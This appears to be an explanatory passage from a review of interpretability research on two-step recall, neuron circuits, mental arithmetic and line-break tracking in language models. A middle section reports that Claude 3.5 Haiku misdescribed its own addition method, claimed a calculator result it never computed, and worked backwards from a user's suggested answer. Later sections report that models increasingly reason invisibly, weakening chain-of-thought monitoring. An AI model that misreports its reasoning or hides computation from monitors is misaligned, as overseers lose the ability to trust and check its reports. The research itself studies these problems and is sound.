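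These five swaps are good evidence that Haiku has a reusable second step, but they don't show how often it reasons this way. Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku "routinely" takes several reasoning steps internally, a stronger claim than their case studies can support.

### An unstated diagnosis

An unstated step matters more when someone has to act on the result. In another example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a patient's symptoms. The model formed candidate diagnoses without writing them down and used them to choose a question about another symptom that could support the diagnosis. A doctor who saw only the question would not know which diagnosis prompted it, or whether the model had considered others. The features could reveal this, at least when the dictionary contains features for the relevant conditions.

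Newer models appear to do more of this kind of internal reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Tracing the same step through neurons

Finding the "Texas" features in Haiku required a large CLT that took a lot of compute to train. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues traced the same kind of prompt without a dictionary, using the ordinary MLP neurons of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

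Arora and colleagues get round the neurons' nonlinearity with an attribution method called RelP, which treats the model as if it were much simpler on the prompt in question. Like an attribution graph, it holds attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed. It also simplifies the neurons. In Llama, each neuron's activation *h* is a product involving two numbers, *g* and *u*, that the model computes from the residual stream:

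$$h = g\,\sigma(g)\,u$$

The factor σ(*g*) lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a soft switch. RelP fixes it at the value it has on the prompt, which leaves only *g* times *u*, scaled by a constant. The score of a neuron *v* is then its activation times the gradient of the quantity to be explained, *m*:

$$\mathrm{score}(v) = v(\mathbf{x})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

For the capitals questions, *m* is the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.5 has a score of 1.5, so it accounts for 1.5 units of that sum.

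RelP halves the gradients wherever two numbers like *g* and *u* are multiplied, because otherwise the credit would double each time a path passed through an MLP. Suppose *g* is 2, *u* is 3 and the fixed factor is 1, so the activation is 6. Multiplying each number by its unhalved gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 for *g* and 3 × 2 = 6 for *u*, a total of 12, which is twice the activation.

One backward pass gives the scores of all the neurons. A common alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between a reference input and the real one. It took ten passes in these experiments and gave less accurate results.

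RelP leaves the model's forward pass unchanged, so it has no reconstruction error or error nodes. But the factors it holds fixed are specific to one prompt, so the strength of a connection between two neurons may not carry over to other prompts, whereas the virtual weight between two transcoder features at the same token largely does.

### How neurons compare with SAE features

Before turning to state capitals, Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". The benchmark has four sentence patterns, some of which put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, they used 300 sentence pairs to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

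To test a circuit *C*, they ran the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with everything outside the circuit set to its average activation. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the average gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect verbs. Its value is *m*(*M*) for the intact model and *m*(∅) for a model with every candidate unit set to its average. If the gap is 5 in the intact model, 0 with every candidate unit averaged and 4 with only the circuit running, faithfulness is 0.8. The researchers also disabled the circuit and checked that the preference for the correct verb disappeared.

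The size of the circuits depended heavily on where they measured the neurons. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The nonlinear function acts on each of these activations separately, which favors keeping different information in different neurons. The mixed outputs aren't subject to this pressure.

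With integrated gradients, circuits made of SAE features were still slightly smaller than circuits made of neurons. With RelP, this difference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the preference for the correct verb almost perfectly, and disabling them removed nearly all of it. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in two Gemma 2 models.

A circuit with few neurons can still be complex, however. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed roughly 100,000 connections between them to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

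### The Texas circuit in Llama

To study two-step recall, Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions about state capitals, including "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They removed 12 neurons that are active on everything, then kept those that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total. For the Dallas question, this left 257 of the model's about 459,000 neurons.

From these neurons they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which an earlier project had generated with language models. The 23 fall into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku, despite the different model and units of analysis. Arora and colleagues call this striking, but they picked the neurons by hand, already knowing the six groups, and left out 234 others. Some of the neurons also fit their group names only loosely. The "Dallas" group has two neurons, one mostly for Houston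 and the other for various places in Texas, so the second could equally belong to the "Texas" group. One of the three "say Austin" neurons is for words ending in "un".

The steering results are better evidence because they don't depend on the descriptions. The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", usually in the way the group's name implies. For example, suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made Llama name the capital of another state. Suppressing "state" also had little effect in Haiku, presumably because "Dallas" is enough to identify Texas. Hand-picking doesn't easily explain why the same group hardly matters in both models.

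One late-layer neuron in the "say a capital" group had a surprisingly large effect. Its description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value, the researchers could flip the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Llama would then answer "Texas" instead of "Austin", the same mistake Haiku made when researchers suppressed its "capital" features.

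So finding the "Texas" step did not require the dictionary, at least in Llama. The agreement between the two studies also makes it less likely that the step in Haiku is an artefact of the CLT. But suppressing "Texas" neurons is a less specific test than the California swap, because it doesn't determine which capital the model will name instead.

### Why the 2025 comparison favoured transcoders

Anthropic's researchers compared the CLT with per-layer transcoders and raw neurons when they introduced it in 2025. Both kinds of transcoder clearly beat neurons on every measure, including how easily a language model could interpret the units and how much of each graph led back to the prompt rather than to errors. This seems to contradict Arora and colleagues' findings, but the two comparisons differ in several ways.

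The most important difference is the method for choosing neurons. The Anthropic team set every neuron below a certain activation to zero and built graphs from the rest. This threshold can discard a weakly active neuron that strongly affects the answer and keep a strongly active one that has no effect on it. The 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues removed by hand are active everywhere, so an activation threshold might well have kept them. RelP instead ranks neurons by their estimated effect on the output. As Arora and colleagues point out, the obvious control would have been to keep Anthropic's tracing method and replace the CLT's features with neurons, but the 2025 paper doesn't report that experiment.

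The studies also measured success differently. Arora and colleagues asked whether a set of neurons preserves one behaviour in the original model. They compared neurons with SAEs on agreement, but did not run the CLTs or per-layer transcoders that had performed best in 2025. The Anthropic team scored whole graphs on a wide range of text and gave credit for short paths, which a CLT produces by design. No one has yet run the same test on CLT features and RelP-selected neurons in the same model. Until someone does, it is reasonable to believe both that a small set of neurons can isolate a behaviour and that transcoders produce graphs that are easier to read.

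### The dispute over neurons in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader case for neurons. Cammarata argued that researchers had misread early evidence as superposition, the main reason for training dictionaries. The best-known example came from an image model, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find it, now argues that it isn't superposition because no later neuron reads that combination back out.

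Cammarata also retrained the image model with a better architecture, in sizes spanning a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a bigger network had several. If superposition were at work, the smaller versions should have packed unrelated things into the same neurons.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Many apparent oddities turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends heavily on how many weak activations one counts and on what one calls a single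 job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, the experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because most random text is unrelated to any given neuron. A harder test was to simulate the neuron's activity token by token from its description alone. Replacing the neuron with this simulation undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.

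In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied that nobody knows whether these techniques work on AI companies' closed models, and also noted that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate new and unexpected behaviour. A small rise in average loss is weak evidence that a technique can do this, since rare behaviour barely affects the average.

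Two researchers at Anthropic, the company that had done most to promote dictionaries, came to a similar view of neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. To read these contributions as words, they used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

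One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic in its inputs, but it promotes "John" in both cases. Its automatic description, from the same collection that Arora and colleagues used, omits the name. This suggests that such descriptions can miss a neuron's role in a circuit, and that some of the 234 neurons outside the hand-picked Texas group may also have clear roles.

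Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. To make a model misstate a fact, they usually had to alter many neurons, most of which stood for related ideas. They take this to mean that the fact is spread across many neurons but still readable. This fits the Texas circuit, in which hundreds of neurons contribute. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

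The most direct reply to Goodfire concerned scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep on a token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs went up about twentyfold. The number also rose with size in the other families of dense models, which have no separate experts:

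| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The Goodfire result also looks less impressive when the pruning includes an expert that Tigges and colleagues left out, which processes every token. With that expert included, inneratom-ai found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, compared with the original 7.8%.

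These numbers mean that a complete account in terms of neurons gets longer as models grow. Individual neurons could still be interpretable, since a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token, each with one clear function. The Dallas circuit can be much smaller, at 257 neurons, because it only has to explain one answer, while keeping the loss low requires preserving everything the model predicts about the next token. The CLT for Haiku describes a token with about 235 features on average, but it leaves part of the computation in error nodes.

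Superposition may also occur in one part of a transformer and be rare in another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, but all the layers share a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers per token. If Linsefors is right, neurons might be enough to trace how a model gets from Dallas to Texas, but reading what the residual stream stores at a single position, such as the newline in a couplet, could still require a dictionary.

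## Mental arithmetic and the explanations models give of it

Researchers label features and neurons from samples of text, which can miss part of what a feature or neuron does. Arithmetic allows a stricter check, because researchers can run a model on every problem of a given kind and see exactly when a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues did this for all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They looked most closely at how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Haiku doesn't need the "calc:", but they included it to compare Haiku with 18L, a small model that adds much better with it.

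### Operand plots

An operand plot is a square grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Each of the 10,000 points stands for one problem, and its shade gives the feature's activity at the "=" token. The shape of the active area shows which problems the feature responds to:

| Shape | What the feature detects | Example from the 36+59 graph |
|---|---|---|
| one band parallel to an axis | the rough size of one number | add something near 57 |
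| lines ten apart, parallel to an axis | the last digit of one number | add something ending in 9 |
| a small patch | the rough size of both numbers | something near 36 plus something near 60 |
| a grid of dots ten apart | the last digit of both numbers | something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| a broad diagonal band | the rough size of the sum | the sum is near 92 |
| diagonal lines ten apart | the last digit of the sum | the sum ends in 5 |

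The plot describes the feature completely for these problems, so it leaves much less room for judgement than a label such as "transit infrastructure". It doesn't cover other kinds of text, where some of the same features are also active.

### Two paths to 95

Haiku estimates the size of the answer and works out its last digit separately. In the simplified graph that Lindsey and colleagues give, the two paths run side by side:

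- **Approximate size:** features for the rough size of the numbers excite a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This excites a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 excite a "6 plus 9" feature, which excites a feature for sums ending in 5.

The estimate of about 92 and the final digit 5 are together enough to give 95. The nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105, both further from 92, so the estimate only has to be right to within about 5. Haiku also doesn't need to carry a 1, because an estimate of the whole sum already includes the ten from 6 + 9.

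Ameisen and colleagues call features like "6 plus 9" *lookup table* features because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. Their fuller graph has another path of medium precision. The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, which raise the logit of the answer.

### Why no feature can detect a sum in one step

A more direct design would connect features for the two numbers straight to a feature for their sum. No single feature can make that step. Suppose one is meant to fire whenever two numbers add up to 5. As long as attention and scaling stay the same, its input is a contribution *u* from the first number, a contribution *v* from the second, and a constant *c*:

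$$h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

The problems 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both have the right sum. Exchanging their second numbers gives 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which don't. But both pairs of problems use the same four contributions, so their total inputs are equal:

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If the feature's threshold is 1 and the two correct problems each give it an input of 1.2, the inputs from the two incorrect ones add up to 2.4. At least one of those inputs must be 1.2 or more, so the feature will also fire for a sum of 4 or 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the *parallelogram constraint*.

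A lookup feature avoids the problem by detecting a single combination. If "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" each contribute 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the feature fires only when both are present. A feature in a later layer can then detect sums ending in 5 by collecting input from the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8, 1 + 4 and so on.

The constraint applies to any unit that puts one sum of its inputs through a threshold, including simple neurons and CLT features. Neurons that multiply two such sums, like those in Llama, can avoid it. In a model with such neurons, a CLT might show a lookup step that the model doesn't take.

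### Suppressing the 6 and the 9

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set each group of features in turn to −1 times its normal activity. When they suppressed the last-digit features on either number, the later steps of the last-digit path switched off, while the estimate of 92 stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough size did the reverse.

With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit fits the surviving estimate, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if Haiku had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such digits. Both answers support the claim that the paths are separate, because only the last digit went wrong. Why those particular wrong digits appear is still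 unexplained, and the match between 98 and 9 + 9 may be a coincidence.

Suppressing the "6 plus 9" feature spread Haiku's answers over a range of about 5, and suppressing the features for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely.

These tests concern one problem, so the researchers also looked at how the features connect in general, using the virtual weights between features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Most of the connections made sense given the operand plots, and they ran in the same order, from the numbers to lookup features to sums. Almost no feature represented the full answer before the last few layers.

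Other researchers had reached compatible views. Nikankin and colleagues studied neurons and described addition in language models as a "bag of heuristics". Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how models represent numbers and found components for a number's size and for its remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Some of Haiku's features, such as one for numbers that start with 9, don't fit that scheme.

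### The same lookup in other texts

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in texts that contain no sum. One is a table of astronomical measurements, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. The feature fires just before the end time of a measurement that began at minute 6 and ended 39 minutes later, at minute 45.

Another is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year next. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995. In the graph, Lindsey and colleagues found five features they recognised from simple arithmetic, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is a better test than suppressing the 6, because the researchers substituted a particular wrong sum and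 the predicted year ended in that sum's last digit. They don't know how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

Sometimes the sum is only a step towards the answer. Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Its "4 + 5" features promote the output "9", as they would if the addition were the whole problem. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the "4 + 5" features also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate value. The 9 contributes to the answer but isn't written out, much like "Texas" in the question about Dallas.

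### Haiku's account of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in a chat and then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. The researchers made a graph for the "95" in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the chat format hadn't made Haiku switch to the school method.

The account is partly right, since Haiku does combine 6 and 9 to find the last digit. But for the tens, the graph shows an estimate of the whole sum rather than a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because a model learns to add and to explain addition separately. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which presumably describe the school method. It learns to add through whatever internal changes improve its predictions, and nothing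 in training makes the explanation match the method.

Haiku wrote this explanation after its answer, so the explanation can't have affected the answer. A *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, can affect the answer because the model reads its own earlier text as input. One might therefore expect a chain of thought to describe more accurately how the model reached its answer.

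### A real calculation, an invented one and one worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues examined three chains of thought in which Haiku needed a number partway through a calculation:

| Number needed | What Haiku wrote | Source of the number in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| square root of 0.64 | the correct root | features for the square root of 64 |
| cosine of 23,423 | a result it attributed to a calculator | no visible calculation, apparently a guess |
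| cosine of 23,423, after the user suggested a final answer of 4 | 0.8, to be multiplied by 5 | the suggested 4, divided by 5 |

The square root is the faithful case because the written step matches the graph. For the cosine, Haiku had no calculator and couldn't compute the answer directly. Lindsey and colleagues call its response "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard to whether it is true. The evidence is that no calculation appears in the graph, which is weak evidence because error nodes could hide one. The researchers also note that a guess could draw on some knowledge, such as that the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1.

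The evidence is stronger for the backwards calculation. In the graph, features for the user's "4" and for dividing by 5 lead to a "4 / 5 → 0.8" feature and then to features that promote "8", a path that shouldn't be there if Haiku were computing the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. The value 0.8 alone is not enough to identify the method, because the true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which also rounds to 0.8.

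In a simpler test that needs no access to the model's features, Lindsey and colleagues varied the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, it always reached the correct answer, though with some second-guessing on the way.

One reader of Anthropic's summary compared the backwards calculation to planning a rhyme, because in both cases Haiku starts from an end point and writes something that leads to it. But the user supplies the end point in the cosine problem, while Haiku has to find candidate rhymes itself when it writes the couplet.

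These findings come from three prompts and two mathematical functions in one model. The prompts were artificial, and the researchers had a clear idea beforehand of what they would find, which made the task much easier than auditing a model for unknown faults. The researchers also can't explain why Haiku attends to the user's suggestion, because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed.

### Written reasoning and internal computation since 2025

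Researchers can test many more questions if they don't look inside the model. In a common test, they add a hint to a question and check whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it in its reasoning. Anthropic used this test to track an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet during training with rewards based only on outcomes. The model's score for mentioning hints rose substantially at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and at 20% on GPQA, a set of harder science questions. A model can omit a hint and still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly, so these low scores show that the text is often incomplete, but not that most of it is false.

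Written reasoning seems more trustworthy when the model depends on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work supporting this view, and *Reasoning Theater* (2026) provides direct evidence from two models. The study used probes to predict each model's final answer during its reasoning, and in separate runs it interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer at once. On easier questions, both methods gave accurate answers from the start, well before the text indicated one, which means much of the text on those questions was for show. On harder questions, the models' internal answers improved roughly in step with the text.

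*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a similar dependence in two small Qwen 2.5 models on 200 school maths problems. When the researchers stopped the models after each written step and asked for the answer, the models had it early less than 5% of the time, and their accuracy rose gradually over the steps. The study also suggests why written steps looked useless in some earlier experiments, where researchers corrupted the steps of a finished solution and checked whether the model's answer changed. If the solution still states an answer, the models tend to copy it and ignore the steps, even though they needed such steps to find an answer themselves.

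Haiku's addition fits this pattern because the model can answer 36 + 59 without writing anything first. The cosine fits less well, because Haiku couldn't calculate it with or without written steps, but wrote some anyway. Needing the written steps probably helps only if the model can carry them out.

Lindsey and colleagues wondered whether unfaithful reasoning has internal signs that hold across prompts and could be used to detect it automatically. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) reports a candidate sign on the TruthfulQA question set, where the model's internal states and the words it wrote changed in more similar ways when the reasoning was faithful, especially near the end.

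*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) proposes a test of faithful reasoning based on SAE features. The test records the residual stream where the model gives its answer, once without reasoning and once after it, and checks whether both answers rely on the same features. It assumes that faithful reasoning should lead to the same features as answering directly. This is questionable, because a model that uses its written steps may well reach its answer through different features.

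### Harder problems without written steps

Models can now do much more than two-digit addition without writing out their reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, without letting them write any reasoning before the answer. They measured each task by how long it takes a person, then estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. This estimates how much reasoning a model could leave out of its text. Ward and colleagues don't claim that models do leave it out, and they note that some write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

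OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was far ahead of that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026. The figure is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, leaving too few hard tasks to show where it fails. A direct fit gave 150 minutes. The researchers lowered this to about 19 by adding ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assuming Astra would fail them all. Astra scored 100% on arithmetic but only 31% on sudoku.

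In one experiment, the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each competition maths problem. Astra's accuracy rose from 77% to about 89%. The numbers contain no information about the problem, so the extra tokens most likely helped by giving the model more positions at which to do computation that doesn't appear in the text.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists this among several changes that weaken oversight. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best model AISI had previously tested solved problems that would take such a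 student about 6 minutes.

Some of this seems to follow from ordinary progress in training. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as the models grow more capable.

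## Line breaking: an intermediate quantity spread over many features

"Texas" is an easy intermediate step to look for because it is a single, named concept. Models also have to represent quantities that vary over a range, and a dictionary of features describes these less neatly. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last line break, a quantity that never appears in the text.

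Much of the text that models train on has lines of limited width, including source code, email archives and court rulings. To predict where a line breaks, a model has to track how many characters the current line has used, infer the limit from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. People can see this at a glance, but a model receives only token numbers, which don't show how long each token is. Even so, when ordinary prose was rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line at every width.

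Their main example has a limit of 50 characters and stops at "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, and " aluminum", with its space, would take it to 51. Haiku gives a line break a probability of 79%. With atomic number 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which fits, so Haiku writes it. The limit isn't given in the prompt. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have taken it to 53, so the limit could be anywhere from 49 to 52. A limit of 52 would leave room for "aluminum" and a full stop, which may be one reason why the probability of a line break isn't higher.

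### Features that each cover a range

In outline, the attribution graph for the line break starts with features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line. These excite features for the number of characters remaining, which, together with a "say aluminum" feature, excite features that predict a line break.

Each part of this outline stands for a family of features. The researchers used a weakly causal crosscoder, a relative of the CLT, with 10 million features. They averaged each feature's activity at every character count and found ten features, in early layers, whose activity rises and falls smoothly as the count increases. None represents an exact count. On "called", one active feature covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another roughly 45 to 65. At most counts, two features are active, and the features for higher counts cover wider ranges. Place cells in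 animal brains, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, divide up a track in a similar way.

Dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, so this division doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run. Some ranges were still split among several features. For example, three features cover about 20 to 45 characters, but one fires at any line width, another fires more on wide lines, and the third fires more at positions close to the limit.

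### One curve in six dimensions

Haiku represents the count in a way that falls between two simpler schemes. One would store the count as a distance along a single direction. To keep neighbouring counts distinguishable, the vector for 150 would have to be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and normalisation would then shrink the differences between counts. The other would give every count its own direction, which would take up 150 dimensions.

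To find it, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after an early layer over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 average vectors. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and six directions captured 95% of the variance. In the space of these six directions, the averages lie along one twisting curve, and each count corresponds to a position on it. The ten features correspond to ten points along the curve. Combining the two or three features that are active at a time reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near those points.

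A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, so the probe alone would wrongly suggest that the model represents the count along a single straight line.

A small example shows how a curve can hold many positions in few dimensions. Suppose the positions lie around a circle, and the model stores the angle θ as five numbers:

$$\mathbf{v}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\left(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos 2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin 2\theta\right)$$

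All these vectors have length 1, and the similarity of two of them depends only on the angle Δ between their positions:

$$\mathbf{v}(\theta)\cdot\mathbf{v}(\theta+\Delta) = \frac{1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos 2\Delta}{5}$$

The similarity is 1 for identical positions. It falls to 0 at 72 degrees and about −0.25 at 108 degrees, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. The researchers found the same kind of ripple in Haiku. Vectors for nearby counts are alike, those for more distant counts point partly in opposite directions, and those for counts still further apart are slightly alike. They call this *ringing* and show that it results from packing many positions into few dimensions. A construction from sines and cosines, like the one above, explains at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than the best choice of the same number of dimensions.

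Two interventions show that Haiku uses the curve. When the researchers removed the subspace from an early layer, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum prompt, they also replaced the average vector **μ** for the true count with the one for another count *c*:

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{42} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{c}$$

They did this in three adjacent early layers at "called", and made a matching change at "also". Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether Haiku broke the line. This is a more exact test than most feature steering, because the researchers set the quantity to a chosen value that Haiku would normally represent, without exaggerated steering strengths.

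### How attention compares the count with the limit

The comparison takes place in attention. An attention head multiplies the residual stream at the current token by a matrix to get a *query*, and the residual stream at each earlier token by another matrix to get a *key*. The score for an earlier token is the dot product of query and key:

$$\mathrm{score} = (W_Q\,\mathbf{x}_q)\cdot(W_K\,\mathbf{x}_k) = \mathbf{x}_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

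Softmax turns the scores into the attention pattern, which determines how much the head copies from each token.

Newline tokens in Haiku represent the width of the line they end, on a separate curve from the one for character count. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call *boundary heads* align the two curves. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but Gurnee and colleagues found a maximum cosine similarity of only about 0.25. The boundary head's query and key matrices raise this to about 1 and match each count with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous newline when the current line is almost full. A random head in the same layer shows hardly any such pattern.

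In the circle example, this is a rotation. One fixed matrix turns **v**(θ) into **v**(θ + ε) for every θ, so a head with that matrix gives its highest score when the width is ahead of the count by ε, whatever the width is. If the values were represented along a straight line instead, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing with the count without peaking near the limit.

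A single boundary head can't measure the distance precisely, and one produces similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates all the distances that matter. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in this estimate of the characters remaining. As with the count, removing that subspace mainly affected line breaks, and changing the estimate changed the prediction in the aluminum prompt.

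Attention also affects the count about four times as much as the MLPs do. At the start of a line, several heads in the first layer attend to the last newline, then spread their attention over recent tokens as the line continues. One head attends to the newline for about four tokens while promoting counts of 5 to 20. Once it no longer attends to the newline, the line so far must be about eight tokens long, so it promotes a count of about 40. It lowers this estimate if the tokens are short and raises it if they are long. Five such heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

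### Deciding whether the word fits

About a third of the way through the model, boundary features activate near the end of the line, whatever the next word is. Later features also depend on that word. *Break predictors* fire only if the likely next token is too long for the remaining space, and *break suppressors* fire only if it just fits. The most influential feature in the aluminum graph is a break predictor. It raises the logit of the line break and lowers that of "aluminum", and its two largest inputs come from "say aluminum" and a boundary feature.

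At about 90% of the model's depth, the number of characters remaining, *r*, and the length of the next token, *l*, vary in directions at right angles to each other. When the two are plotted against each other, a straight line separates the cases where the line should break, with *l* greater than *r*, from the rest. On real text, a boundary of this kind scored an AUC of 0.91 for telling line breaks from other tokens, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some errors occur because Haiku doesn't always predict the right next word. The researchers expect the full mechanism to be more complex, since it has to handle words of several tokens.

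The choice resembles the one between "a" and "an" because the model has to represent "aluminum" to choose the token before it. Gurnee and colleagues call "aluminum" the planned next word. However, their interventions change the counts but not the word, so they don't establish that the same representation of "aluminum" later produces the word after the break. The mechanism also seems to cover only the most likely word. If Haiku shifted probability to the line break from every word too long to fit, the words that fit would keep the probabilities they have in the same text without line breaks, but the two distributions were quite different.

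### Text that upsets the count

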